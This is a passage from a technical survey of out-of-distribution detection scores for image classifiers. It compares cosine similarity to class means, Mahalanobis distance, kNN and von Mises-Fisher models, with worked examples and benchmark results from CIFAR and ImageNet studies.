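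The class-mean form can also score parts of an image. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses it to measure how novel each part is, with features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. It uses this form instead of a density model because, according to the paper, density estimates are unreliable with so many features and DINOv2 encodes meaning in the angles between its features.

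### When discarding the norm helps

Discarding the norm helps when it varies for reasons unrelated to whether the class is familiar. For example, *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) notes that a density model could reject a perfect picture of a cat merely because its feature norm is unusually high. In that paper's experiments, scaling features to length one before fitting the density model substantially improved detection of far-OOD images. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) cites reports that feature norms in face recognition reflect the quality of the photograph. If so, a score that increases with the norm could be lower for a known face when the picture is blurred.

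Unfamiliar images can also have unusually long feature vectors. Logits grow with vector length, so a detector based on logits may accept such an image even if its vector doesn't point toward any class. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier argue that this is why angle-based scores overtook logit-based ones on far-OOD data in their tests of convolutional networks. Their main evidence is the change in rankings, which could have other causes.

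### When the norm carries information

More often, OOD inputs have shorter feature vectors than ID inputs. Training with the usual classification loss pushes the network to produce large norms on its training images, but nothing pushes it to do so on other images. *T2FNorm* (2023) explains this more specifically for networks with ReLU. A positive value in the feature vector indicates that the image contains something the network learned to detect, and an unfamiliar image produces fewer positive values. Scaling the unfamiliar image's short vector up to length one can make it look like the vector of a familiar image.

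Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, tested the effect of adding the feature norm back to a cosine-based score. To compute the basic score, they subtract the overall mean from the feature vector, take the cosine between the result and the predicted class's weight vector, and multiply by the length of that weight vector. They then added a small multiple of the feature vector's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. For a ResNet-50 on OpenOOD's five ImageNet test sets, this raised the average AUROC from 84.4% to 88.6%. The same addition raised the AUROC of a kNN score from 82.4% to 86.4%. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 90.5% with or without the norm.

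Only part of the ImageNet gain comes from length. The L1 norm equals the Euclidean norm multiplied by a factor that depends only on direction and is larger when activity is spread over many features. Adding the Euclidean norm instead produced about a third of the gain, with an average of 85.8%. The comparison is rough because Liu and Qin chose the best of four weights for each norm, but it suggests that the plain cosine also misses useful information about direction.

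The norm isn't reliable on its own either. The L1 norm alone averaged 78.9% AUROC in the same ImageNet tests, and Müller and Hein found networks that violate the assumption behind norm-based detectors.

### What the score loses by ignoring spread

Suppose a class has mean (10, 0, 0), and its second and third features are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.2. The inputs (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 2) both have a cosine of 0.981 with the class mean, so no cosine threshold can accept the first and reject the second. But the first is one standard deviation from the mean, like many training examples, and the second is ten, so their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 100.

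The cosine score gives equal weight to every direction at right angles to the class mean. This amounts to assuming that the features scatter evenly around each class direction, which is one reason to qualify the label "non-parametric". The score therefore does not amplify differences in directions where the features vary little. That hurts detection when those directions contain the signal, as Kamoi and Kobayashi found for house numbers, but helps when they contain mostly noise, as in the near-OOD tests of Ren and colleagues.

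A single threshold also allows the same angle around every class mean, even though spread can differ between classes. The Mahalanobis score with a tied covariance has a similar limitation. Liu and Qin's factor for the length of the weight vector partly corrects the cosine score by allowing a wider angle for classes with longer weight vectors, since these classes tend to have larger decision regions. In their tests, it worked better than the plain cosine.

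### Angles in high dimensions

Angles can be informative because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. If we pick two directions at random in $D$ dimensions and rotate the axes so that the first lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of a unit vector along the second. The squares of that vector's $D$ coordinates add up to one, so by symmetry each square averages $1/D$. The cosine also has a mean of zero by symmetry, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{D}$.

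The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d. In two dimensions this is 0.71, so a cosine of 0.3 means very little. In 1,024 dimensions it is 0.031, and a cosine of 0.3 is almost ten standard deviations above zero. Taking the maximum over many classes raises the score for a random input only slightly. With 1,000 random class directions, the largest cosine would typically be about 0.10.

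Real feature vectors aren't random directions, however. Many networks apply ReLU just before the features, so no feature is negative and no cosine can be below zero. As a rough model, suppose that all the entries of two unrelated feature vectors are independent, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. In high dimensions their cosine is then close to

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}$$

If the features' mean equals their standard deviation, the expected cosine is 0.5, which is sixteen times the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions. Features that can be negative show the same effect if their mean vector is large, because every feature vector then leans in the direction of that mean.

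*Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that, in an ordinarily trained network, the average cosine with the class means was 0.94 for ID inputs and 0.81 for OOD inputs. Both values are high, so a high cosine alone does not show that an input is ID. It has to be high compared with the cosines of other ID inputs, and the usual way of setting the threshold accounts for this. But a large shared component can still hide useful differences, because it dominates every angle.

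### Subtracting the overall mean

Centring removes the shared component by subtracting the overall training mean $\mu_0$ from both vectors before computing the cosine:

$$\cos(z-\mu_0,\;\mu_c-\mu_0)$$

Centring the features on their overall mean can change which inputs look familiar. Suppose that two equally common classes have means (10, 1) and (10, −1), so the overall mean is (10, 0). Inputs at (12, 0) and (10, 0.1) have nearly identical cosine scores of 0.995 and 0.996. After centring, the inputs become (2, 0) and (0, 0.1), and their scores are 0 and 1. The first input scores 0 because it differs from the overall mean only in a direction that does not separate the classes.

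The second input lies almost halfway between the classes, yet its centred score is perfect because its tiny deviation from the overall mean happens to point towards one of them. This is a drawback of the centred score, which ignores distance from the overall mean just as the ordinary score ignores distance from zero. The Mahalanobis score doesn't depend on the choice of origin, since it uses only differences between the input and the class means.

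Demirel, Fumero and Locatello (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles*, tested several origins for a related detector, which measures the angle at the origin between a feature vector and its projection onto a decision boundary. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, FPR95 was 25.0% with the overall mean as the origin, 32.4% with a point made of the largest feature values, and 43.0% with the mean of the predicted class. The comparison shows that the choice of origin matters, but it did not include the original zero point, so it does not show how much centring improves on uncentred features.

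Centring also clarifies how class means relate to weight vectors. Late in training, networks tend towards neural collapse, in which the features of each class cluster tightly around their mean and the class means spread out evenly. In the limit, any two centred class means have a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes, which is −0.11 for ten classes and −0.001 for a thousand. Liu and Qin show that, in the same limit, the centred features of each class point along its weight vector. Without centring, the features also contain the overall mean, which the weight vectors need not contain. Real networks only approach this limit, but the tendency appears early. In a CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, centred ID features were closer to their weight vectors than OOD features by epoch 50 of training.

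### Class Typical Matching

Nguyen and colleagues started from a detector that uses the largest logit. They argued that the norms and the bias in the logit could mislead the detector, so they kept only the cosine. They then found that class means worked better than weight vectors. Their rule accepts an input if its largest cosine with a class mean is above a threshold. It needs no retraining, and the threshold is the only constant to tune.

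The advantage of class means was largest on CIFAR-100. With a DenseNet, a convolutional network whose layers each receive the outputs of the earlier ones, the AUROC was 80.3% for the unmodified network, 75.0% for the cosine with weight vectors and 89.1% for the cosine with class means. With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, both cosines gave 92.5%. The weight vectors may have done poorly on CIFAR-100 partly because Nguyen and colleagues didn't centre the features. Although class means improved detection, assigning each image to the class mean with the highest cosine lowered the DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.1% to 71.7%.

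The main tests used six OOD sets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet (iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures). The average FPR95 values were:

| ID data | Network | Cosine | kNN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-101 | 18.2% | 16.6% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-101 | 41.8% | 42.3% | 55.4% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 38.9% | 54.3% | 87.4% |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 52.8% | – | 63.6% |

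The cosine score was about as good as kNN on CIFAR and clearly better on ImageNet. The CIFAR comparison somewhat favored kNN, because Nguyen and colleagues tried six values of $k$ and reported the best result.

The comparison with Mahalanobis distance is harder to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues cite the 2018 method and don't mention normalising the features for it, although they note that normalisation greatly improves kNN. The baseline probably used raw features. If so, the two scores differ in their use of both the norm and the covariance, and we can't tell from the results which difference mattered. With the ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of about 42% on both SUN and Places. This is worse than guessing, which suggests a more basic problem than a poor estimate of the spread.

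The averages also hide large differences between datasets. With MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, the cosine score had an FPR95 of 14.5% on Textures, compared with 92.4% for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance did better on Places and on SUN, a collection of scene photographs, where its FPR95 was 47.8%, against 71.3% for the cosine score. Without Textures, Mahalanobis distance averaged 54.0% over the remaining three datasets, against 65.6% for the cosine score.

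Nguyen and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They consider a small change to the last layer's weights that makes the network less certain about a class mean, and measure how similarly it would affect the input. Let $p$ and $p'$ be the softmax probabilities for the input and the class mean, and let $u$ assign equal probability to every class. For predicted class $k$, the measure of influence is

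$$K(\mu_k,z) = \cos(p'-u,\;p-u)\,\cos(\mu_k,z)$$

For the class mean, the model puts almost all the probability on that class, so the first factor is positive. According to the paper, a low cosine indicates low influence, which can be a sign of an OOD input.

The formula is correct, but it doesn't justify the detector, so the case for the cosine score depends on the experiments. The first factor varies between inputs, so ranking by influence can differ from ranking by cosine. With ten classes, for example, that factor is 1 if the network puts all the probability on one class and 0.67 if it splits the probability equally between two. The argument also assumes, without proof, that OOD inputs have low influence. A cosine of feature vectors appears in the formula for any network with a linear last layer, whatever its inputs, because the effect of changing that layer's weights is always proportional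 to the features.

### One line per class

Zaeemzadeh, Bisagno and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Union of 1-Dimensional Subspaces*, had already used angles two years earlier, but with a retrained network. They represent each class by a line through the origin, the one that fits the class's training features best. Its direction $v_c$ is the first singular vector of the matrix of those features. The score is based on the smallest angle between the input's feature vector and any of the lines:

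$$\min_c \arccos \frac{|z^\top v_c|}{\|z\|}$$

The absolute value gives opposite directions the same score, since both lie on the same line. If the features of a class cluster around a mean far from zero, the line passes close to that mean and the ranking is similar to the cosine score's.

To make the features fit such lines, Zaeemzadeh and colleagues replaced the last layer with one that uses only absolute cosines. They fixed its weight vectors at right angles to one another before training, which requires at least as many feature dimensions as classes. After training, about 98% of CIFAR-10 images were within two degrees of a class line. At test time, they drew 50 slightly different versions of the network's weights and estimated the probability that the angle would fall below a threshold.

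This training is meant to make each class spread out in only one direction, so that even a slight deviation in any other direction stands out. If the wide direction runs along the class line, the cosine score doesn't need to divide by the variance, because movement along the line leaves the angle unchanged and the class has little spread away from the line.

The tests suggest that the training alone contributed little. With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and shrunken ImageNet pictures as OOD data, the AUROC was:

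| Network | One set of weights | 50 sampled sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Retrained with perpendicular class vectors | 95.9% | 98.5% |

Classification accuracy fell slightly, from 96.0% to 95.4%. Without sampling, the angle worked almost as well on the ordinary network as on the retrained one, so most of the final improvement came from combining retraining with sampling.

The full method beat the softmax baseline but not the Mahalanobis detector. On the four OOD sets for CIFAR-10, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) was 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for the Mahalanobis detector. Unlike the angle method, the Mahalanobis detector was tuned on OOD examples, which gave it an advantage. As with Class Typical Matching, the comparison is between whole systems, so it does not isolate the effect of replacing a distance with an angle.

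## How the two scores are related

For vectors of length one, distance and angle determine each other, and the cosine score is almost a special case of the Mahalanobis score. The cosine score also ranks inputs by their density under a simple probability model, so calling it "non-parametric" is questionable.

### From distance to cosine

For two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length one, multiplying out the squared distance gives

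$$\|u-v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - 2u^\top v = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$$

The squared distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 2 for vectors at right angles and 4 for opposite vectors.

Now suppose that the feature vector and all the class means have length one, and that the tied covariance is equal in all directions, with variance $\sigma^2$ in each. Multiplying by the inverse covariance then just divides by $\sigma^2$, so

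$$d_c^2(z) = \frac{2 - 2\cos(z,\mu_c)}{\sigma^2}$$

The class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance also has the largest cosine similarity. A higher cosine score always means a higher Mahalanobis score, so the two scores rank all inputs identically and have the same AUROC and FPR95.

Real features don't meet these conditions exactly. A tight cluster of unit vectors varies little in the direction of its mean, because vectors that moved that way would leave the sphere, so a single tight class can't have equal variance in all directions. A tied covariance can come close to equal variance only by averaging over many classes whose means point in different directions. Mahalanobis++ scales every feature vector to length one but still fits a covariance, so its score generally differs from the cosine score.

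### Why the class means matter

The average of several unit vectors is shorter than one unless they are all the same. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71. If the mean of class $c$ has length $r_c$, the squared Euclidean distance from a unit vector $z$ is

$$\|z-\mu_c\|^2 = 1 + r_c^2 - 2r_c\cos(z,\mu_c)$$

For a single class, the distance still falls as the cosine rises. But the two scores can rank inputs differently when $r_c$, the length of the class mean, differs between classes. This length equals the average cosine between the class's training features and their mean, so a loosely clustered class has a shorter mean.

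Suppose a tight class has $r_c = 0.9$, a loose class has $r_c = 0.6$, and their means are at right angles. Input A has a cosine of 0.55 with the tight class and 0 with the loose one. Input B has a cosine of 0.50 with the loose class and 0 with the tight one. The cosine score ranks A as more in-distribution. But A's squared distance to its nearest mean is 0.82 and B's is 0.76, so the distance score reverses the ranking.

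A single distance threshold therefore corresponds to a different cosine threshold for each class. If the limit on squared distance is 0.8, an input needs a cosine of at least 0.56 with the tight class to be accepted, but only 0.47 with the loose one. The lower requirement is sensible because the loose class is more spread out, but it is a side effect of averaging and reverses when the limit is strict. At a limit of 0.2, an input needs a cosine of at least 0.89 with the tight class and 0.97 with the loose one.

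Rescaling the class means to length one removes the discrepancy. The discrepancy also shrinks as a network approaches neural collapse, because every $r_c$ approaches one.

### The cosine score as a density

The Mahalanobis score ranks inputs by a Gaussian density, and the cosine score has a similar interpretation. Start with a Gaussian centred on a unit vector $\mu_c$, with variance $1/\kappa$ in every direction, and keep only the points on the unit sphere. By the identity above, the density there is proportional to

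$$e^{-\frac{\kappa}{2}\|z-\mu_c\|^2} = e^{-\kappa}\,e^{\kappa\cos(z,\mu_c)}$$

The factor $e^{-\kappa}$ doesn't depend on $z$. Rescaling so that the density integrates to one over the sphere gives the von Mises-Fisher distribution:

$$p(z \mid c) = C_D(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa \mu_c^\top z}$$

This is a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere with its peak at $\mu_c$. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) describes it as the Gaussian's natural counterpart on the sphere. The concentration $\kappa$ controls how tightly the points cluster around the peak. At $\kappa = 0$, they spread evenly over the sphere (*How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, 2022). The constant $C_D(\kappa)$ depends only on $\kappa$ and the number of dimensions $D$.

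Taking the logarithm gives

$$\log p(z \mid c) = \kappa\cos(z,\mu_c) + \log C_D(\kappa)$$

If all classes have the same concentration, the last term is the same for every class and input, so ranking inputs by their highest class density gives the same order as ranking them by the cosine score. In *MARVEL*, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) make the same point about classifiers, whose logits are cosines multiplied by a constant when the classes share a concentration.

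Mahalanobis distance therefore ranks inputs by their likelihood under Gaussians with a shared covariance, and cosine similarity ranks them by their likelihood under von Mises-Fisher distributions with a shared concentration $\kappa$. The Gaussian model requires estimating a full covariance matrix. The von Mises-Fisher model has only $\kappa$ to describe spread, and the cosine score can be computed without estimating it because changing $\kappa$ never changes the ranking.

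A detector could instead add up the densities of all the classes. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) uses the log-likelihood of a von Mises-Fisher model as its score. With equally common classes, that log-likelihood equals a constant plus

$$\log \sum_c e^{\kappa\cos(z,\mu_c)}$$

The score $\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\sum_c \exp(\kappa s_c)$ exceeds the largest cosine by at most $\log(C)/\kappa$, where $s_c$ is the input's cosine similarity to class $c$, $\kappa$ is the concentration, and $C$ is the number of classes. For 1,000 classes and $\kappa = 100$, the difference is at most 0.07. The sum and the maximum should therefore give similar rankings when the classes are tight, though 0.07 can matter when in-distribution and out-of-distribution cosines are close.

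Giving each class its own concentration changes the ranking more. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) does this with a separate $\kappa_c$ learned for each class. In three dimensions, for fairly large concentrations, the log-density is approximately

$$\log\frac{\kappa_c}{2\pi} - \kappa_c\left(1-\cos(z,\mu_c)\right)$$

An input with a cosine of 0.95 to a tight class ($\kappa_c = 50$) gets a score of −0.43. An input with a cosine of 0.92 to a loose class ($\kappa_c = 10$) gets −0.34, so it counts as more familiar despite its lower cosine.

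Anudeep and Sundaresan go further and replace the logit itself. Their version measures how much the normalising constant changes when the input is added to the class's parameters:

$$\ell_c(z) = -\log\frac{C_D\left(\|\kappa_c\mu_c+z\|\right)}{C_D(\kappa_c)}$$

This logit provably approaches the plain cosine as the concentration grows. At smaller concentrations, it curves the boundaries between classes. It still depends on the input only through its cosine with the class direction, because the length in the formula is $\sqrt{\kappa_c^2 + 2\kappa_c\cos(z,\mu_c) + 1}$. Neither this logit nor a separate concentration can distinguish a direction in which the class varies widely from one in which it varies little, if both are at the same angle to the class mean. Distinguishing them requires something like a covariance.

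### A narrow direction that cosine misses

Cosine similarity can even give a higher score to the input that is less typical of the class. The earlier class has mean (10, 0, 0), and its second and third features have variances of 4 and 0.04. Suppose its first feature has a variance of 1 and all three features are independent and Gaussian. For any Gaussian class with three features, 95% of inputs have a squared Mahalanobis distance below 7.8. For this class, 95% also have a cosine similarity above about 0.93 with the mean. The table shows how two new inputs compare with these thresholds.

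| Input | Cosine (accept above 0.93) | Squared Mahalanobis distance (accept below 7.8) |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 3, 0) | 0.958 | 2.25 |
| (10, 0, 1) | 0.995 | 25 |

Both detectors accept the first input. The second input is five standard deviations from the mean in the third feature, which has low variance, so the Mahalanobis detector rejects it. The cosine detector accepts it and gives it a higher similarity score than the first.

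The cosine threshold would have to be above 0.995 to catch the second input, and that would also reject about 62% of the class's own inputs.

### A poor covariance that cosine avoids

Cosine similarity can also do better than Mahalanobis distance. Suppose that two equally common classes have Gaussian features with means (10, 0) and (0, 10). The first class has variances of 25 and 1 along the two axes, and the second has variances of 1 and 25. Each class is therefore stretched along the line from the origin through its mean. The tied covariance is the average of the two class covariances, so both of its variances are (25 + 1)/2 = 13.

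That average covariance matches neither class's own covariance. Its variance is 13 in every direction, so the Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance divided by $\sqrt{13}$. For inputs drawn equally from both classes, the thresholds that accept 95% are a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 7.0 and a cosine similarity of about 0.90.

An input at (2, 2) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of (8² + 2²)/13 = 5.23 from each mean, so the Mahalanobis detector accepts it. Its cosine with each mean is 0.707, so the cosine detector rejects it.

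Rejecting the input is reasonable. With the first class's own covariance, its squared distance would be 64/25 + 4/1 = 6.56, and by symmetry the second class gives the same value. Only about 4% of a class's own inputs lie farther out. The 95% limit would be about 6, so a detector with separate covariances would also reject the input, though narrowly.

The cosine score works in this case without estimating any variances, because the vectors within each class differ mostly in length, which the score ignores. It would lose this advantage if the vectors varied most in directions at right angles to the class means.

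### Is the cosine score non-parametric?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) call cosine similarity non-parametric because it assumes no distribution for the features, and they call Mahalanobis distance parametric. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, however, calls its von Mises-Fisher score parametric. If all its concentrations were equal, that score's class densities would rank inputs exactly as cosine similarity does.

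Both scores can be calculated without assuming a distribution, so the absence of an assumption isn't a good way to tell them apart. The von Mises-Fisher distribution explains when cosine similarity should work well, and the Gaussian distribution explains when Mahalanobis distance should.

A better test of whether a score is parametric, and the one statisticians use, is whether its model can grow with the data. The class-mean cosine score fits no covariance, but it is parametric by this test because it keeps one direction per class, whether the class has a hundred images or a million. Zamzmi and colleagues keep even less, since they compare each image with a single mean vector for all the in-distribution images.

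Both scores can miss out-of-distribution inputs when a class has several clusters of features, because they use only one mean per class. For example, a class that contains two kinds of object might have half of its features near (1, 0) and half near (0, 1). An input halfway between the two groups has a cosine of 1 with the class mean, although no training image lies near it, while typical training images have a cosine of only about 0.71. Similarly, an input exactly at a class mean gets a Mahalanobis distance of zero even if the class has no examples there.

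*Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives each class several centres, with the same number for every class. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* lets the number vary, on the grounds that a fixed number is wasteful for simple classes and insufficient for complex ones. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) goes all the way and places a von Mises-Fisher distribution on every training feature. For a class with $n$ training features $z_1,\dots,z_n$, the density is

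$$\hat p_c(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_D(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa z_i^\top z}$$

This model measures similarity by cosine but is non-parametric, because every new training image adds detail to it. Whether a detector is parametric or non-parametric depends on whether it compares an input with a few fitted centres or with the training features themselves.

### The nearest-neighbour score

The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score is the clearer non-parametric example. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) made it a standard detector for neural networks. The method scales all the training feature vectors to length one and stores them. It scales a new input's feature vector in the same way to get $z$, then computes the score $-r_k(z)$, where $r_k(z)$ is the Euclidean distance from $z$ to the $k$-th closest stored vector.

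Because all the vectors have length one, the identity applies again:

$$r_k(z)^2 = 2 - 2\cos\left(z, z_{(k)}\right)$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training feature. The kNN score therefore ranks inputs by a cosine too, but with a training example instead of a class mean.

The distance also gives an estimate of density. A region that reaches just to the $k$-th neighbour contains a share $k/n$ of the $n$ training features. The surface of a sphere in $D$ dimensions has $D-1$ dimensions of its own, so the size of a small region grows as $r_k^{D-1}$. Dividing the share by the size gives

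$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k}{c\,n\,r_k(z)^{D-1}}$$

with $c$ a constant. A smaller distance means a higher estimated density, and ranking inputs requires only $r_k$.

Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on $r_k$ makes the same decisions as the optimal classifier would with the estimated densities, provided that OOD inputs are equally likely anywhere outside the dense regions of the training data. But the density estimates may be poor. The error bound they cite includes the term $(k/n)^{1/(D-1)}$, which must be close to zero for the bound to guarantee an accurate estimate. For ImageNet, with $k = 1{,}000$, about 1.2 million images and 2,048 features, it is 0.997. Real features may vary in far fewer dimensions, which would make the term smaller, but the theorem alone doesn't explain why the method works on ImageNet.

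With $k = 1$, one odd training image can make an unfamiliar input look familiar, while a very large $k$ blurs separate groups together. Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 on validation data and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The ImageNet value is close to the number of training images in one class, so the score there reflects a fairly broad neighbourhood. Using the average distance to the $k$ nearest features instead of the $k$-th distance made little difference.

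Scaling the feature vectors to length one lowered FPR95 on ImageNet by 61.05 percentage points, from about 99.5% to 38.5%. ID inputs had longer feature vectors than OOD inputs, so without scaling, the distances between ID inputs could be large just because their vectors were long.

### What the 2022 comparison isolates

The best-known result in the paper compares kNN with SSD+, a detector from Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, that applies Mahalanobis distance to a network trained to pull images of the same class together. With the same ResNet-50 trained in this way on ImageNet, the average FPR95 was 63.24% for SSD+ and 38.47% for kNN, a gain of 24.77 points. The kNN score was better on all four OOD sets. These are the average FPR95 values from the paper's main comparisons, where "contrastive" refers to the SSD+ type of training:

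| ID data and network | Training | Mahalanobis | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 37.9% | 30.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Contrastive | 16.5% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 82.0% | 50.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | Contrastive | 60.5% | 35.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 87.4% | 54.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Contrastive | 63.2% | 38.5% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | Ordinary | 54.7% | 42.6% |

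Both detectors in each row use the same trained network, so the gain comes from the detectors, not better features. Sun and colleagues attribute the large ImageNet gap to the Gaussian assumption, which they consider less plausible with so many classes and such varied data.

But the detectors differ in more than that assumption. Sehwag and colleagues also scale features to length one, so scaling probably doesn't explain the difference in the contrastive rows. They model all the training features as a single cluster, because this worked best in their tests on the last block of the network. If Sun and colleagues kept that setting, the 24.77 points are the gain over one Gaussian for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, not over the usual Mahalanobis score with a mean for each class. Ren and colleagues had found that ignoring the classes can reduce the Mahalanobis score's performance to near chance on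 near-OOD data.

The ordinary rows have the same problem as the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues. The Mahalanobis baseline probably used raw features, so those rows combine the effects of scaling features to unit length and replacing the Gaussian with kNN. Neither set of results directly compares kNN with a class-wise Mahalanobis score on unit-length features.

On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Mahalanobis distance had a lower FPR95 than kNN on three of the five OOD sets, including house numbers (9.2% against 24.5%). Its average FPR95 was still higher than kNN's because it did very badly on two sets of scene photographs.

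Two other results suggest that kNN's success doesn't come from being non-parametric. On their contrastive CIFAR-10 network, Sun and colleagues tested five other detectors that they class as non-parametric. The best had an FPR95 of 37.3%, far worse than the 16.5% of the parametric SSD+. In Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, the cosine score, which uses one centre per class, beat kNN, which stores every training feature.

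(The kNN and Mahalanobis figures in that comparison match Sun and colleagues' own, so Nguyen and colleagues probably copied them. The two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence that Mahalanobis distance does badly on ImageNet.)

### Cosine after whitening

One way to combine the two scores is to whiten the features, as Mahalanobis distance does, and then measure angles. Yousef, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *No Shifted Augmentations (NSA)*, took this idea from face recognition. For a training feature $z_i$ and a new input $z$, they compute

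$$u_i = \Sigma_0^{-1/2}(z_i-\mu_0), \qquad v = \Sigma_0^{-1/2}(z-\mu_0), \qquad \cos(u_i,v)$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of all the training features. Their main score uses the largest cosine with any training feature. They convert it to an angle, which reverses the order but changes nothing else.

Whitening can correct the cosine score's result in the first worked example. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation leaves the class mean at (10, 0, 0) and moves the two inputs to (10, 1.5, 0) and (10, 0, 5). Their cosines with the mean are now 0.989 and 0.894, and the 95% threshold is about 0.97, so the whitened cosine accepts the first input and rejects the second.

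Unlike the formula of Yousef and colleagues, this calculation whitens the features without first subtracting the mean. If the mean is subtracted, the squared length of $v$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the overall mean, the class-free score with which Kamoi and Kobayashi detected house numbers so well, and the cosine discards that length. An input could then be fifty standard deviations from the mean and still have a high cosine similarity to a training feature that deviates in the same direction.

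Yousef and colleagues treated one class at a time as familiar and all the others as OOD, then averaged the results over classes. They trained ResNet-18 networks with SimSiam and SimCLR, two methods that learn from images without labels. They also tested a version that compares the input with the mean of the training features instead of the nearest one. (Their formula for this version can't be literally right, because subtracting the mean from itself leaves a zero vector, which has no direction.) The AUROC values for the pooled output of the last convolutional block were:

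| Data and training | Mean, plain | Mean, whitened | Nearest, plain | Nearest, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimSiam | 84.9% | 90.5% | 91.9% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-100, SimSiam | 72.1% | 82.7% | 84.8% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 75.7% | 88.4% | 86.7% | 89.3% |

Whitening raised the AUROC by 6 to 13 points when the detector compared inputs with a single mean. When the detector used the nearest training feature instead, whitening lowered the AUROC slightly in two cases and raised it by 2.6 points in the third. A plausible reason is that the stored features already show where the data spread out, so a covariance adds little. A single mean lacks this information, and the covariance supplies much of it.

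Each of these tests had only one familiar class, so they don't show how well whitened cosine works when a detector has to cover a thousand classes.

### Adding the two kinds of evidence

In *COMBOOD*, Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) compute the kNN and Mahalanobis scores separately and add them, and they call the result semi-parametric. The kNN part uses unit-length features from the layer before the classifier, as in Sun and colleagues' method. The Mahalanobis part uses the smallest and largest values that enter each activation layer. *COMBOOD* transforms these values to make their distribution more symmetric, standardises them, and fits one mean and one covariance $M$ without class labels. It also adds 1 to each variance, which limits the influence of directions with very little variance.

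If $m(x)$ is the resulting Mahalanobis distance for input $x$, the combined score is

$$-\sqrt{D}\,\log r_k(z) \;-\; \tfrac12 m(x)^2 \;+\; \text{constant}$$

The second term is a Gaussian log-density. The first resembles the logarithm of the kNN density estimate, but its factor is $\sqrt{D}$ instead of $D-1$. With 512 features, that is about 23 instead of 511. The formula therefore gives the neighbours much less weight than adding the two log-densities would.

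The AUROC values on OpenOOD's tests were:

| ID data | OOD group | Mahalanobis part | kNN | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 84.8% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.5% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 70.8% | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 79.5% | 82.4% | 85.9% |
| ImageNet | Near | 62.8% | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet | Far | 88.2% | 98.0% | 98.4% |

(The ImageNet groups follow an older division that counts iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near-OOD.)

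The combination beat kNN in five of the six groups, by 0.4 to 3.5 points. The exception was near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, where kNN alone was 1.4 points better. Rajasekaran and colleagues gave the two parts no adjustable weights so that users wouldn't have to choose them. As a result, a weak Mahalanobis signal can make the combination worse than kNN alone.

The benefit is clearer on individual datasets. For the CIFAR-100 network, the Mahalanobis part detected house numbers with an AUROC of 98.8%, compared with 84.2% for kNN. On CIFAR-10 images, kNN did better, with 77.0% compared with 68.0% for Mahalanobis. The combined score reached 97.7% on house numbers and 75.4% on CIFAR-10, within two points of the better part each time. This makes it useful when the kind of unfamiliar input isn't known in advance.

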